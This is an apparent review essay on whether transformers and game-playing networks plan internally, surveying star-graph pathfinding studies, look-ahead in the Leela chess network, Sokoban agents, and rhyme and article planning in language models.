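The model receives only a list such as 5–3, 4–8, 2–9, 4–1, 7–2, 6–0, 1–5, 4–7, 8–6. The correct first step is 1, but nothing near the centre indicates this, because nodes 7, 8 and 1 each connect to the centre and to one node further out. All the arms are equally long, and the numbers are random for each graph. If the target were 9, the correct first step would be 7, even though the connections would be the same. A model that ignores where the arms lead picks the correct first step a third of the time.

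The answer is easy to find by working backwards. Node 3 connects to 5, 5 connects to 1, and 1 connects to the centre. This takes three lookups, each depending on the one before. A model that can do this for any target chooses its step because of where that step leads. But it doesn't have to compare the arms, so it could solve the puzzle without searching in the sense of the 2019 definition.

### Failure on whole paths

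Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained models to write out the whole path from the centre to the target. They used 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. A small transformer, a version of GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text, and a recurrent model called Mamba all fit the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs, the models chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. Training some of the smaller models for up to 500 passes through the data didn't help.

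Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the standard way of training language models, in which the model predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier ones, even if it would have written something else. Once it has seen the first step, it can predict the next node by finding the only connection that leads outwards. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for it, they gave the models a random first step, and almost every model followed that arm to its end, whether or not the target was there.

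The cheat leaves only the first step to train the model to plan, and a single answer gives it little to learn from. Suppose the solution needs five lookups in a row, and the model could learn any of ten operations at each stage. Only one of the 100,000 possible combinations is right. If any operation is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so a combination with four correct operations scores no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the time needed to learn from such an all-or-nothing signal grows exponentially with the number of operations.

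*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) gives a related proof that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, the problem of deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones. Knowing every entry except one gives no information about whether the total is odd. In the experiments in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the model first learns to write the centre, then to put the target at the end, and then to fill in the middle with the cheat. Its choice of first step stays at chance on new graphs while it memorises the training graphs.

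Two changes to the training show that the task itself isn't too hard. When Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the path in reverse, starting from the target, even models trained from scratch learned it. When they instead hid the correct earlier tokens, which makes the cheat impossible, most models failed to fit even the training graphs, but models did learn to plan on some of the easier graphs. These models learned the nodes nearest the target first and worked back towards the centre, so the later nodes seem to have provided the intermediate supervision that the cheat had removed.

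### Success with mixed difficulties

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much better results by changing the mix of training problems. Their graphs had up to 41 nodes, with one-way connections that never form a loop. The model had to give only the next step towards a target. In the paper, "lookahead" means the number of steps ahead a model must look to be sure of its choice.

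A six-layer transformer trained on ordinary random graphs did badly when the lookahead was long. These graphs usually need only one or two steps of lookahead, and longer lookaheads become exponentially rarer, so the model saw few examples of them. Saparov and colleagues then designed graphs without useful shortcuts and included every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally often. After training on 883 million examples, the same kind of model found the right step almost every time. A model trained on star graphs with arms of different lengths also did reasonably well on this balanced set, so a transformer can learn from star graphs even when it gives only the first step.

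Training on problems of mixed difficulty helps because a model can learn parts of the solution to long problems from short ones. It can learn the first lookup from a problem with a short path, then the second from a slightly longer one. If each of five stages has ten possible operations, learning them one at a time means trying at most 50 options, instead of 100,000 combinations. In a graph problem, the later stages mostly repeat the same operation, so they may be even easier to learn.

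Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the model solves these problems. For each node, the model stores a set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds a node at the edge of this set and adds the nodes stored as reachable from that one, so the set can double in size. This is the same idea as path doubling, applied to every node at once. The researchers identified the algorithm by altering individual attention weights and using activation patching to see what information each weight depended on. The algorithm accounted for almost all the examples they analysed in the trained models, but not for the behaviour of an untrained one.

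This is good evidence against the strong form of the stacked-heuristics view. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes an optimisation procedure as clean if it applies the same simple step repeatedly, and gradient descent found such a procedure for a task much like solving mazes. But the learned version was less tidy than the textbook algorithm, since many of its merges didn't use the largest sets available, probably because the model had more layers than it needed. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. The researchers had removed the shortcuts that a heuristic could use, so the result doesn't show what training does when shortcuts are available.

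As the graphs grew, the proportion of eight-layer training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero. In a separate test on graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models didn't reliably need less training. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone probably won't produce robust search. But they tested models far smaller than commercial ones, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

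Adding difficult problems can even do harm. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which nodes in a random graph are connected by a path. The models were nearly perfect on new random graphs but failed almost completely on a graph made of two separate chains. They had learned to treat two nodes as connected if both had many neighbours, which is usually right in a random graph.

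Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve this task for paths of up to $3^L$ steps, or nine steps for two layers. Each chain had ten nodes, so its longest path was nine steps and two layers were enough. The model failed because the training graphs included paths longer than this. On those graphs, the correct algorithm runs out of layers and misses the connection, while counting neighbours often gives the right answer, so training strengthens that heuristic. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with longer paths, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm.

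This may help explain why training on mixed difficulties worked so well for Saparov and colleagues. A six-layer model that doubles its reach in each layer could in principle cover 64 steps. None of their problems needed more than 20, so the training set included hard problems but none beyond that limit.

### The discovery ceiling

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, went back to star graphs but gave every graph in a training run arms of the same length, so the model couldn't learn from shorter arms. The model had to name only the first step, which ruled out the Clever Hans cheat. The shortest arms they used had three nodes, because with two the model can just name the node next to the target.

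They tested 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms separately, and counted a length as solved if the model did clearly better than chance for at least one of these numbers of arms.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Longest arm solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million weights | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
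| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with three examples in the prompt | none | 7 |

The small transformer learned from scratch, while the Qwen models and GPT-4o had already learned from ordinary text and then received further training on the graphs. OpenAI doesn't let the public train GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt it, with its written reasoning switched off. Without the examples, it reached five steps.

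The small transformer also failed when the arms had four nodes, the length used in one set of Bachmann and Nagarajan's tests, so its success at three steps does not contradict those results. In training, the model first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy up to chance. It then either jumped abruptly to almost perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs. An all-or-nothing training signal should produce this pattern, because a partly correct plan scores no better than a guess.

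A lack of layers can't explain the failure at four steps, because the small transformer had eight layers and versions with 16 and 32 did no better. Adding attention heads or using more numbers per token didn't help either. Larger language models easily handled ten arms, which the small transformer couldn't do even at three steps, but they managed only one or two more steps.

The clearest evidence that discovery is the bottleneck comes from testing models on arms longer than the ones they trained on. Models trained directly on arms of six to eight nodes never got above chance, but models trained on arms of five could solve some graphs at those lengths. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the limit, though their detailed results for GPT-4o, which stayed above chance up to four steps beyond its training length, imply nine.

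The models' mistakes on these longer arms suggest that they work backwards. Qwen 2.5-7B usually picked the right arm but named a node too far from the centre, as if it had started at the target and stopped too soon. In the graphs with four and five arms that the small transformer solved, its early layers attended to the target and its later layers to nodes nearer the centre. This pattern in the attention weights fits the mistakes well, but Xu and colleagues didn't intervene on it to test whether the model relies on it.

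When they trained the language models to write out each backward step, the models learned to solve graphs with arms of 20 nodes within about 20 updates. The written steps show which lookup went wrong, so training can correct the lookups one at a time. Xu and colleagues also taught the small transformer to write the steps, then gradually removed them from the training examples. It learned to solve graphs with two arms of six nodes without writing any steps, twice the arm length it had managed through direct training. With three or more arms, it still failed beyond three steps.

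The exact numbers in the table are probably less meaningful than the gap between discovering a plan and carrying it out. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B succeeded with four and five arms but failed with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, so luck in individual training runs may matter near the limit. More runs might find a solution at six steps. GPT-4o had only 100 training graphs. Xu and colleagues point out that more data didn't remove the limit for the open models, but they couldn't test this at scale on GPT-4o.

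### From star graphs to pretraining

Large language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, by predicting ordinary text. This text contains problems that need anywhere from one step of thought to many. In that respect, it resembles the mixed problems on which Saparov and colleagues' models succeeded, so we can't infer from a limit found by training at a single difficulty how deep a plan pretraining could produce. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 did better than any model that Xu and colleagues trained on thousands of graphs, which suggests that pretraining, or whatever other training OpenAI gave the model, teaches some of the skill.

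However, nobody balances ordinary text by difficulty. Easy predictions probably far outnumber those that need a long hidden plan, much as short lookaheads dominated the random graphs on which Saparov and colleagues' model did badly. Text also contains many problems that no model could solve in one pass, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that training on those strengthens heuristics. Pretraining could build up long plans step by step or mostly teach shortcuts, and these experiments don't settle which effect is stronger.

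Xu and colleagues describe star graphs as a lower bound on difficulty because they are simple and have no misleading shortcuts. That is true of carrying out the plan, but discovering it may be unusually hard. In most real tasks, by contrast, a partly correct plan still improves the answer, which gives gradient descent a signal to follow. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such signals might get around part of the bottleneck. But the same signals make heuristics more rewarding, so training won't necessarily find a planner on a task with partial credit.

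They also infer that current models have to write out complex plans, which would help people monitor them. Their experiment with gradually removed steps is a reason for caution, because it put a longer plan inside a forward pass than direct training could. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.4, also predates GPT-6 Astra, which followed longer chains of facts than its predecessor without written reasoning. The limit of seven steps may therefore be out of date, but we can't infer the new limit from Astra's results because chains of facts differ too much from star graphs.

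## Evidence from networks that play games

Heuristics don't work on star graphs, so a network has to plan or guess. In board games, heuristics and planning both help, so networks that play them show which of the two develops during training.

### Strong play in one pass

AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned Go without using human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained its network to predict the moves that the program's own tree search selected, then tested the network with the search switched off. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

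| Player | Tree search | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |

At these ratings, the network alone should win more than a third of its games against the 2015 program, which used search. But adding search raises the network's rating by over 2,000 points, so the network has learned only part of what search can find.

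AlphaGo Zero also learned about ladders surprisingly late in training. A ladder is a forced chase that can run across the whole board, and human players learn to follow one early. This delay might mean that long chains of dependent steps are hard for the network, but that is only a guess based on how the full program played.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a network can learn (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on these 15.3 billion estimates. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which they describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions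 were in its training data, so it hadn't memorised most of the answers.

However, this network evaluates only one move per pass. It needs about 30 passes to choose a move in a typical position, and ordinary software compares the results. Its rating against other programs was also much lower, at 2299. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* reports that the researchers offered several explanations for the gap, including that people tend to resign hopeless games, while programs play on and sometimes benefit from the network's indecisiveness. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The essay criticises the researchers for asking strong players to comment on the network's games but never measuring it against them.

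Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a large transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The transformer could still be using heuristics, since a rule such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight" also works in new positions. Researchers have to examine a network's activations to find out whether it evaluates future moves.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela's network, which has 15 layers and 109 million weights. A similar network is rated above 2600 on Lichess using one pass per move. Leela's developers trained their network to reproduce the results of tree searches that used an earlier network, so it is a distilled network, a kind that is hard to classify by its play.

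In Leela's transformer, every square can attend to every other. The last stage scores a move using only the residual streams of the squares where the move starts and ends. The researchers therefore thought the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They counted each side's moves separately, so the "third move" is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. To remove puzzles that simple heuristics could solve, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle if the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, because otherwise Leela could not be expected to predict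 the third move. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

In one position, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. If Leela chooses the knight move because it foresees the rook move, then information stored at h4 should affect its choice, even though neither the knight nor the pawn goes there.

### Patching one square at a time

To test this with activation patching, Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They looked for a change that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weak network. Simple heuristics tend to miss why such a change matters. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position.

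They measured the damage in log odds. If Leela gives the winning move a probability $p$, its log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, since nothing else in the input had changed. In the last layers, the first move's destination mattered most, because the output stage reads the move's score there. In the middle layers, patching the third move's destination had an unexpectedly large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the 61 squares other than the altered square and these two destinations averaged only 0.55.

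Jenner and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry this information. One head in layer 12, L12H12, had by far the largest effect. It often moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's, which in the example is from h4 to g6. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting just the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so Leela must usually have other routes for the information.

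Other heads seem to compute the third move's consequences. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, for example, the rook heads could identify the squares the rook would attack from its new position. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information away from its destination, but left the link to its starting square intact so that Leela could still represent the move. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines of play, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

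Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination. The probe receives the first move's destination and scores every other square by combining the activations on both squares. Using activations from after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time on puzzles it hadn't seen in training. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the information must come from what Leela learned.

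The probe and intervention results support each other well, but the interventions only damage the information about the third move. Nobody replaced the represented third move with a different one to see whether Leela's first move would change to suit it, which would be a stronger test of look-ahead.

### One line in difficult positions

Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose unusually tactical puzzles, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Chess itself may also favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. The opponent replies on the square where the first move landed in 83% of their puzzles, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. When the opponent replied elsewhere, the effects were generally weaker, and the single attention weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

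The researchers also studied only the best line, so their results don't show that Leela performs a search. Leela could evaluate just one promising line and fall back on a safe-looking move if that line turned out badly. Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes compares lines, but the evidence was only anecdotal. The researchers also don't have a full account of how Leela computes the third move.

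### Patterns that span several moves

One critic argues that all this evidence could be explained by Leela having learned patterns that span several moves, such as an arrangement of pieces in which a sacrifice on one square allows checkmate on another. To recognise such a pattern, the network has to detect that a rook could reach h4, so information about h4 would matter. But a network that relies on patterns must be trained on many versions of each one, while a general method of calculating ahead would also work in unfamiliar positions.

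The critic tested this on chess problems by human composers, which rarely resemble positions from real games. Of 54,424 problems with checked solutions, 1,895 had only one winning move, and 1,274 of these ended in checkmate within nine moves. Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half of the 1,895. The critic then compared Leela's behaviour with what we would expect from a player who calculates:

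- **Length of the solution.** People find longer checkmates harder, but Leela solved longer ones more often. The critic suggests that short problems have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to be clever.
- **Confidence.** A player who has seen a forced checkmate knows that the game is won. Leela also estimates its chance of winning, and for checkmates whose first move it found, the estimate was around 40% regardless of their length. For those it missed, it was around 30%.
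- **Material.** When White had far fewer pieces than Black, Leela's estimate fell to about zero, even in problems where it had chosen the winning move.

The critic accepts that Leela might occasionally look ahead while relying mostly on pattern recognition, but rules out calculation as a substantial reason for its success.

Jenner replied that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela, so it finds the first move partly by luck. The original study had used the weak network to remove such cases, since a move that both networks find is poor evidence that Leela detected anything subtle. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected positions on which networks do badly. Jenner also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and objected mainly to the words "ruled out".

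The low estimates are the critic's best evidence. If Leela had followed a line to checkmate and recognised the result, it should have been far more confident. But we can't tell from the composed problems what happens in ordinary tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions on their own puzzles, measuring Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of the probability of its move. The results were similar, so information stored at the third move's destination square does affect Leela's evaluation in those puzzles.

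Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. If recognising a pattern involves representing a future move and using it to choose the present one, it counts as look-ahead as defined earlier. The critic's argument is more damaging to the claim that Leela runs a general search procedure, but Jenner and colleagues didn't make that claim. In the exchange, Jenner also guessed that most of Leela's weights store knowledge and patterns. The critic proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, to see whether it could reuse a method of calculation. Jenner expected it to learn faster than a new network, but mostly because of its pattern recognition. Neither found an experiment for which they clearly predicted different results.

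### Longer lines and second options

If Leela only stored separate patterns, we would expect it to use different mechanisms for events at different distances. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for representations of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth.

Probes were less accurate at reading the destinations of these moves the later the moves came. For the seventh move, accuracy was low but better than on a random network, and Cruz considers that move close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Patching the fifth move's destination affected Leela's choice in most groups of puzzles. Probes could also find the opponent's moves, but patching gave no clear sign that Leela used their destinations directly.

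The effect depended heavily on the kind of line. It was strongest when the opponent replied on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. It was weakest when the player's later move landed on the same square as the opponent's reply, as in a recapture. The pattern was the same whether these three moves came at the start of the line or later, and L12H12 seemed to carry information back from the fifth move as well as the third. Cruz takes this as a sign of general mechanisms that don't depend on timing. The evidence counts against a separate rule for each distance, but the mechanisms aren't completely general, since L12H12 mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other lines.

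Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line. In 609 puzzles, Leela was almost evenly divided between two good first moves, each with a follow-up on a different square. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. L12H12 seemed to carry information separately within each line.

Leela appears to represent two continuations in one pass, and each affects how likely it is to play the corresponding first move. This is the closest the Leela studies come to finding search. But some of the effect is automatic, because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves strengthens the other. The output stage could therefore choose between the continuations without any earlier layer comparing them. This might still count as a very small search if the scores reflect how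 good each continuation is for the player, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tracked Leela's preferred move from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which feeds activations from an intermediate layer directly into the network's output stage, skipping the later layers. They then held a tournament among these shortened versions of the network.

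| Move read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Final output | 2,268 |

Leela's playing strength rises in the early layers, changes little in the middle ones and then climbs steeply. Its ranking of moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking until the last few layers, whereas the two should steadily converge if Leela were gradually refining one answer. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a greedy capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally to the winning knight sacrifice. This looks more like a series of increasingly sophisticated heuristics than a search that keeps its best candidate so far. But training never required the middle layers to produce a readable move, so they may contain plans that the output stage can't decode.

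Sandmann and colleagues also found many "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate, and about half of these checkmates took the player only two moves.

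An intermediate layer could find the right move by chance, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The results were similar to those on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination mattered in the middle and late layers, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, removing the single attention weight in L12H12 displaced that move from first place 29.9% of the time. Look-ahead therefore seems to have produced at least some of the answers that Leela later dropped.

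The researchers think a learned preference for safe play overrides these answers. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. To test their explanation, they shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's moves. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, while random changes helped much less.

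This shows that caution affects the final choice, but not that the change simply let Leela play answers it had already worked out. On a broader set of puzzles, Leela with the same change solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles favour aggressive play, so a more aggressive Leela should do better on them even without using its look-ahead more. With the change, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

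Leela's training objective doesn't explain the failures either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. If these positions had appeared in training, Leela would have learned to play the solution. The preference for safety probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it fails.

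The forgotten puzzles weaken one side's inference that a wrong move shows Leela failed to look ahead, and the other side's inference that Leela will play a winning line if it represents one. If Leela consistently chose moves for their represented outcomes, it should rarely pass up a checkmate it had found. Look-ahead seems to be one influence on its moves, alongside heuristics that can outweigh it.

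### What the Sokoban network adds

The evidence for planning is stronger in recurrent networks that play Sokoban. Jenner et al. note that Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both used simple probes to find look-ahead in such networks. Taufeeque et al. also rewrote the network's plan and found that its later moves followed the new plan, a test that is missing for Leela.

| Finding | Recurrent Sokoban network | Leela's single pass |
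|---|---|---|
| Probes can read future moves | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to this information affects the present move | Yes | Yes |
| The network follows a plan that researchers have rewritten | Yes | Not tested |
| It drops one route and adopts another | Yes | Preferred moves change between layers, but no known mechanism |
| Extra computing steps improve its play | Yes | Impossible without changing the network |
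| It keeps a plan from one move to the next | Yes | No |

The first two findings don't depend on recurrence, since they appear in networks with and without it. In principle, rewriting a plan doesn't require recurrence either. Someone could try to replace the third move that Leela represents with a different one, but the result would be harder to interpret because Leela keeps no memory between moves.

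The gain from extra thinking time depends on the loop, and Leela has no equivalent setting. Reading Leela's move from an earlier layer makes it play worse, but this removes trained layers rather than giving the same procedure less time.

The path-extending mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* is a harder case. Engineers could unroll a fixed number of its steps into a feedforward network, so the mechanism itself doesn't require a loop. But the Sokoban network can correct a bad path at a later step, even after it has begun to move. Leela would have to make all its corrections within 15 layers, and the published experiments don't show it extending a path and then backtracking.

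## Evidence from language models that plan words ahead

The simplest plan a language model could have is a word it will write later. Researchers can look for a representation of that word in the activations before the model writes it, then test whether the representation affects the words in between. To keep a plan for longer than one word, the model has to store it in the cached results of earlier computation.

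### Why next-word training can reward preparation

Training scores a model on one next token at a time, so it isn't obvious why the model would prepare anything for later. But attention lets a later token read what the model computed at an earlier one, so the error at the later token depends on both. Let $\ell_j$ be the error at token $j$, $\ell$ the total error, and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at token $i$. Gradient descent then follows

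$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The first term improves the prediction made at token $i$. The sum rewards anything computed at token $i$ that helps with later predictions, even if it doesn't help with the current one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Their rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that whatever helps the model predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, a model that has recognised a recipe can use this to predict both the next word and the next fifty. Under either explanation, a probe could read something about later words from the present activations.

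To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models with the sum removed, so that training never rewarded preparation. They first used an artificial task that makes preparation valuable. The model receives a series of numbers and usually only has to repeat the latest one, but occasionally it has to add up sin(10x) for each of the previous ten numbers x. A two-layer model can hardly compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each one when its number arrives. With ordinary training, the model learned to do this even when each sine had less than a 10% chance of being needed. Its error was then 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

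On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights had an average error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, so ordinary training gave the correct token about 13% more probability. A model that couldn't read earlier tokens at all had an error of 5.33. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what this small model gets from earlier tokens. Pre-caching became more important as models got larger, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

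Neither explanation settles whether a model plans. Pre-cached information may have no effect on what the model writes now, in which case it is preparation rather than a plan to reach a goal. A planned word can also be a breadcrumb. Predicting that a sentence will end in "accountant" helps a model predict "an" as the next word, so myopic training would reward that prediction too.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

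Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. They call these units features, and many of them respond to a single recognisable concept. Researchers can trace which features activate which others, then suppress or activate them in the original model to check the result.

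Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two words that rhyme with it, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had guessed instead that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

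Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both words and activated a "green" feature from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. This intervention worked only at the line break.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model no longer set up a comparison and wrote of "a powerful habit". They then injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "fall", for example, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

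Changing Haiku's target changed the words leading to it, so Haiku's choice of words counts as goal-directed, at least on the scale of a line of verse. Leela, the chess network, has not been tested in this way.

The 70% measures how often Haiku follows a plan the researchers imposed, and it is less clear how often Haiku plans without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their 30 million features don't include every word. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku, so much of the later work uses models with public weights.

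### The accountant and the article

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, wanted a definition that would exclude cases where a later word is merely predictable. A probe could easily predict what comes next from a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, but such a model doesn't need a plan. They therefore require an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

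- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write that word later, beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write earlier words that license the planned one, meaning words that make it fit.

The second condition is harder to meet. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and it may fail to write "Austin" without this representation. But the representation doesn't help to produce "is", which the model would write whatever the capital was called. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, a workshop version of the work, has the same two requirements.

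Their main example takes place within a single prediction. The model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to continue. The natural answer is "an accountant", but the article comes first, and the model can only choose correctly between "a" and "an" if it already has some idea of the noun. In the Qwen-3 model with 14 billion weights, Hanna and Ameisen traced the following steps at the word "is":

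1. The description activates features for "accountant".
2. These activate features that promote words beginning with "acc".
3. These activate features that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an", and in the next pass it writes the noun.

All five Qwen-3 models tested, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the largest did equally well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", and the others fell in between. The smaller models' errors were not due to a failure to predict what was coming. In a similar task about dogs leaving, they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

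The researchers tested whether the "accountant" features matter by setting them to zero in cases where a model had been right, and its performance on "an" got worse. In cases where a model had been wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and performance on "an" improved greatly, including in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither intervention did much when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. The middle-sized models seem to have the same mechanism as the largest but often fail to activate it.

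The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through other features, not directly. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared. The model might also be treating "an accountant" as one long word, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same kind of mechanism appeared.

Neither check excludes a simple rule based on the expected noun, such as "before a noun that starts with a vowel sound, write 'an'". A model could learn this rule without representing what would happen if it wrote the wrong article. The result is good evidence of look-ahead, since a represented later word determines the current one, but the plan is very small, with one word between the decision and the target.

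### Couplets in open models

Longer plans were rare in the Qwen models. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines of couplets, and the largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. They traced how it did this and saw little sign of planning at the start of the second line. As that line neared its end, features that represent the end of a line of poetry approaching became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line to get the sound to rhyme with.

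The researchers then replaced the rhyme's sound features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which satisfies the forward condition. The backward condition also requires the rest of the second line to lead better into the new rhyme. The line did change, but the models were no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the changed line than from the original. With the intervention switched off, they completed even the changed line with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

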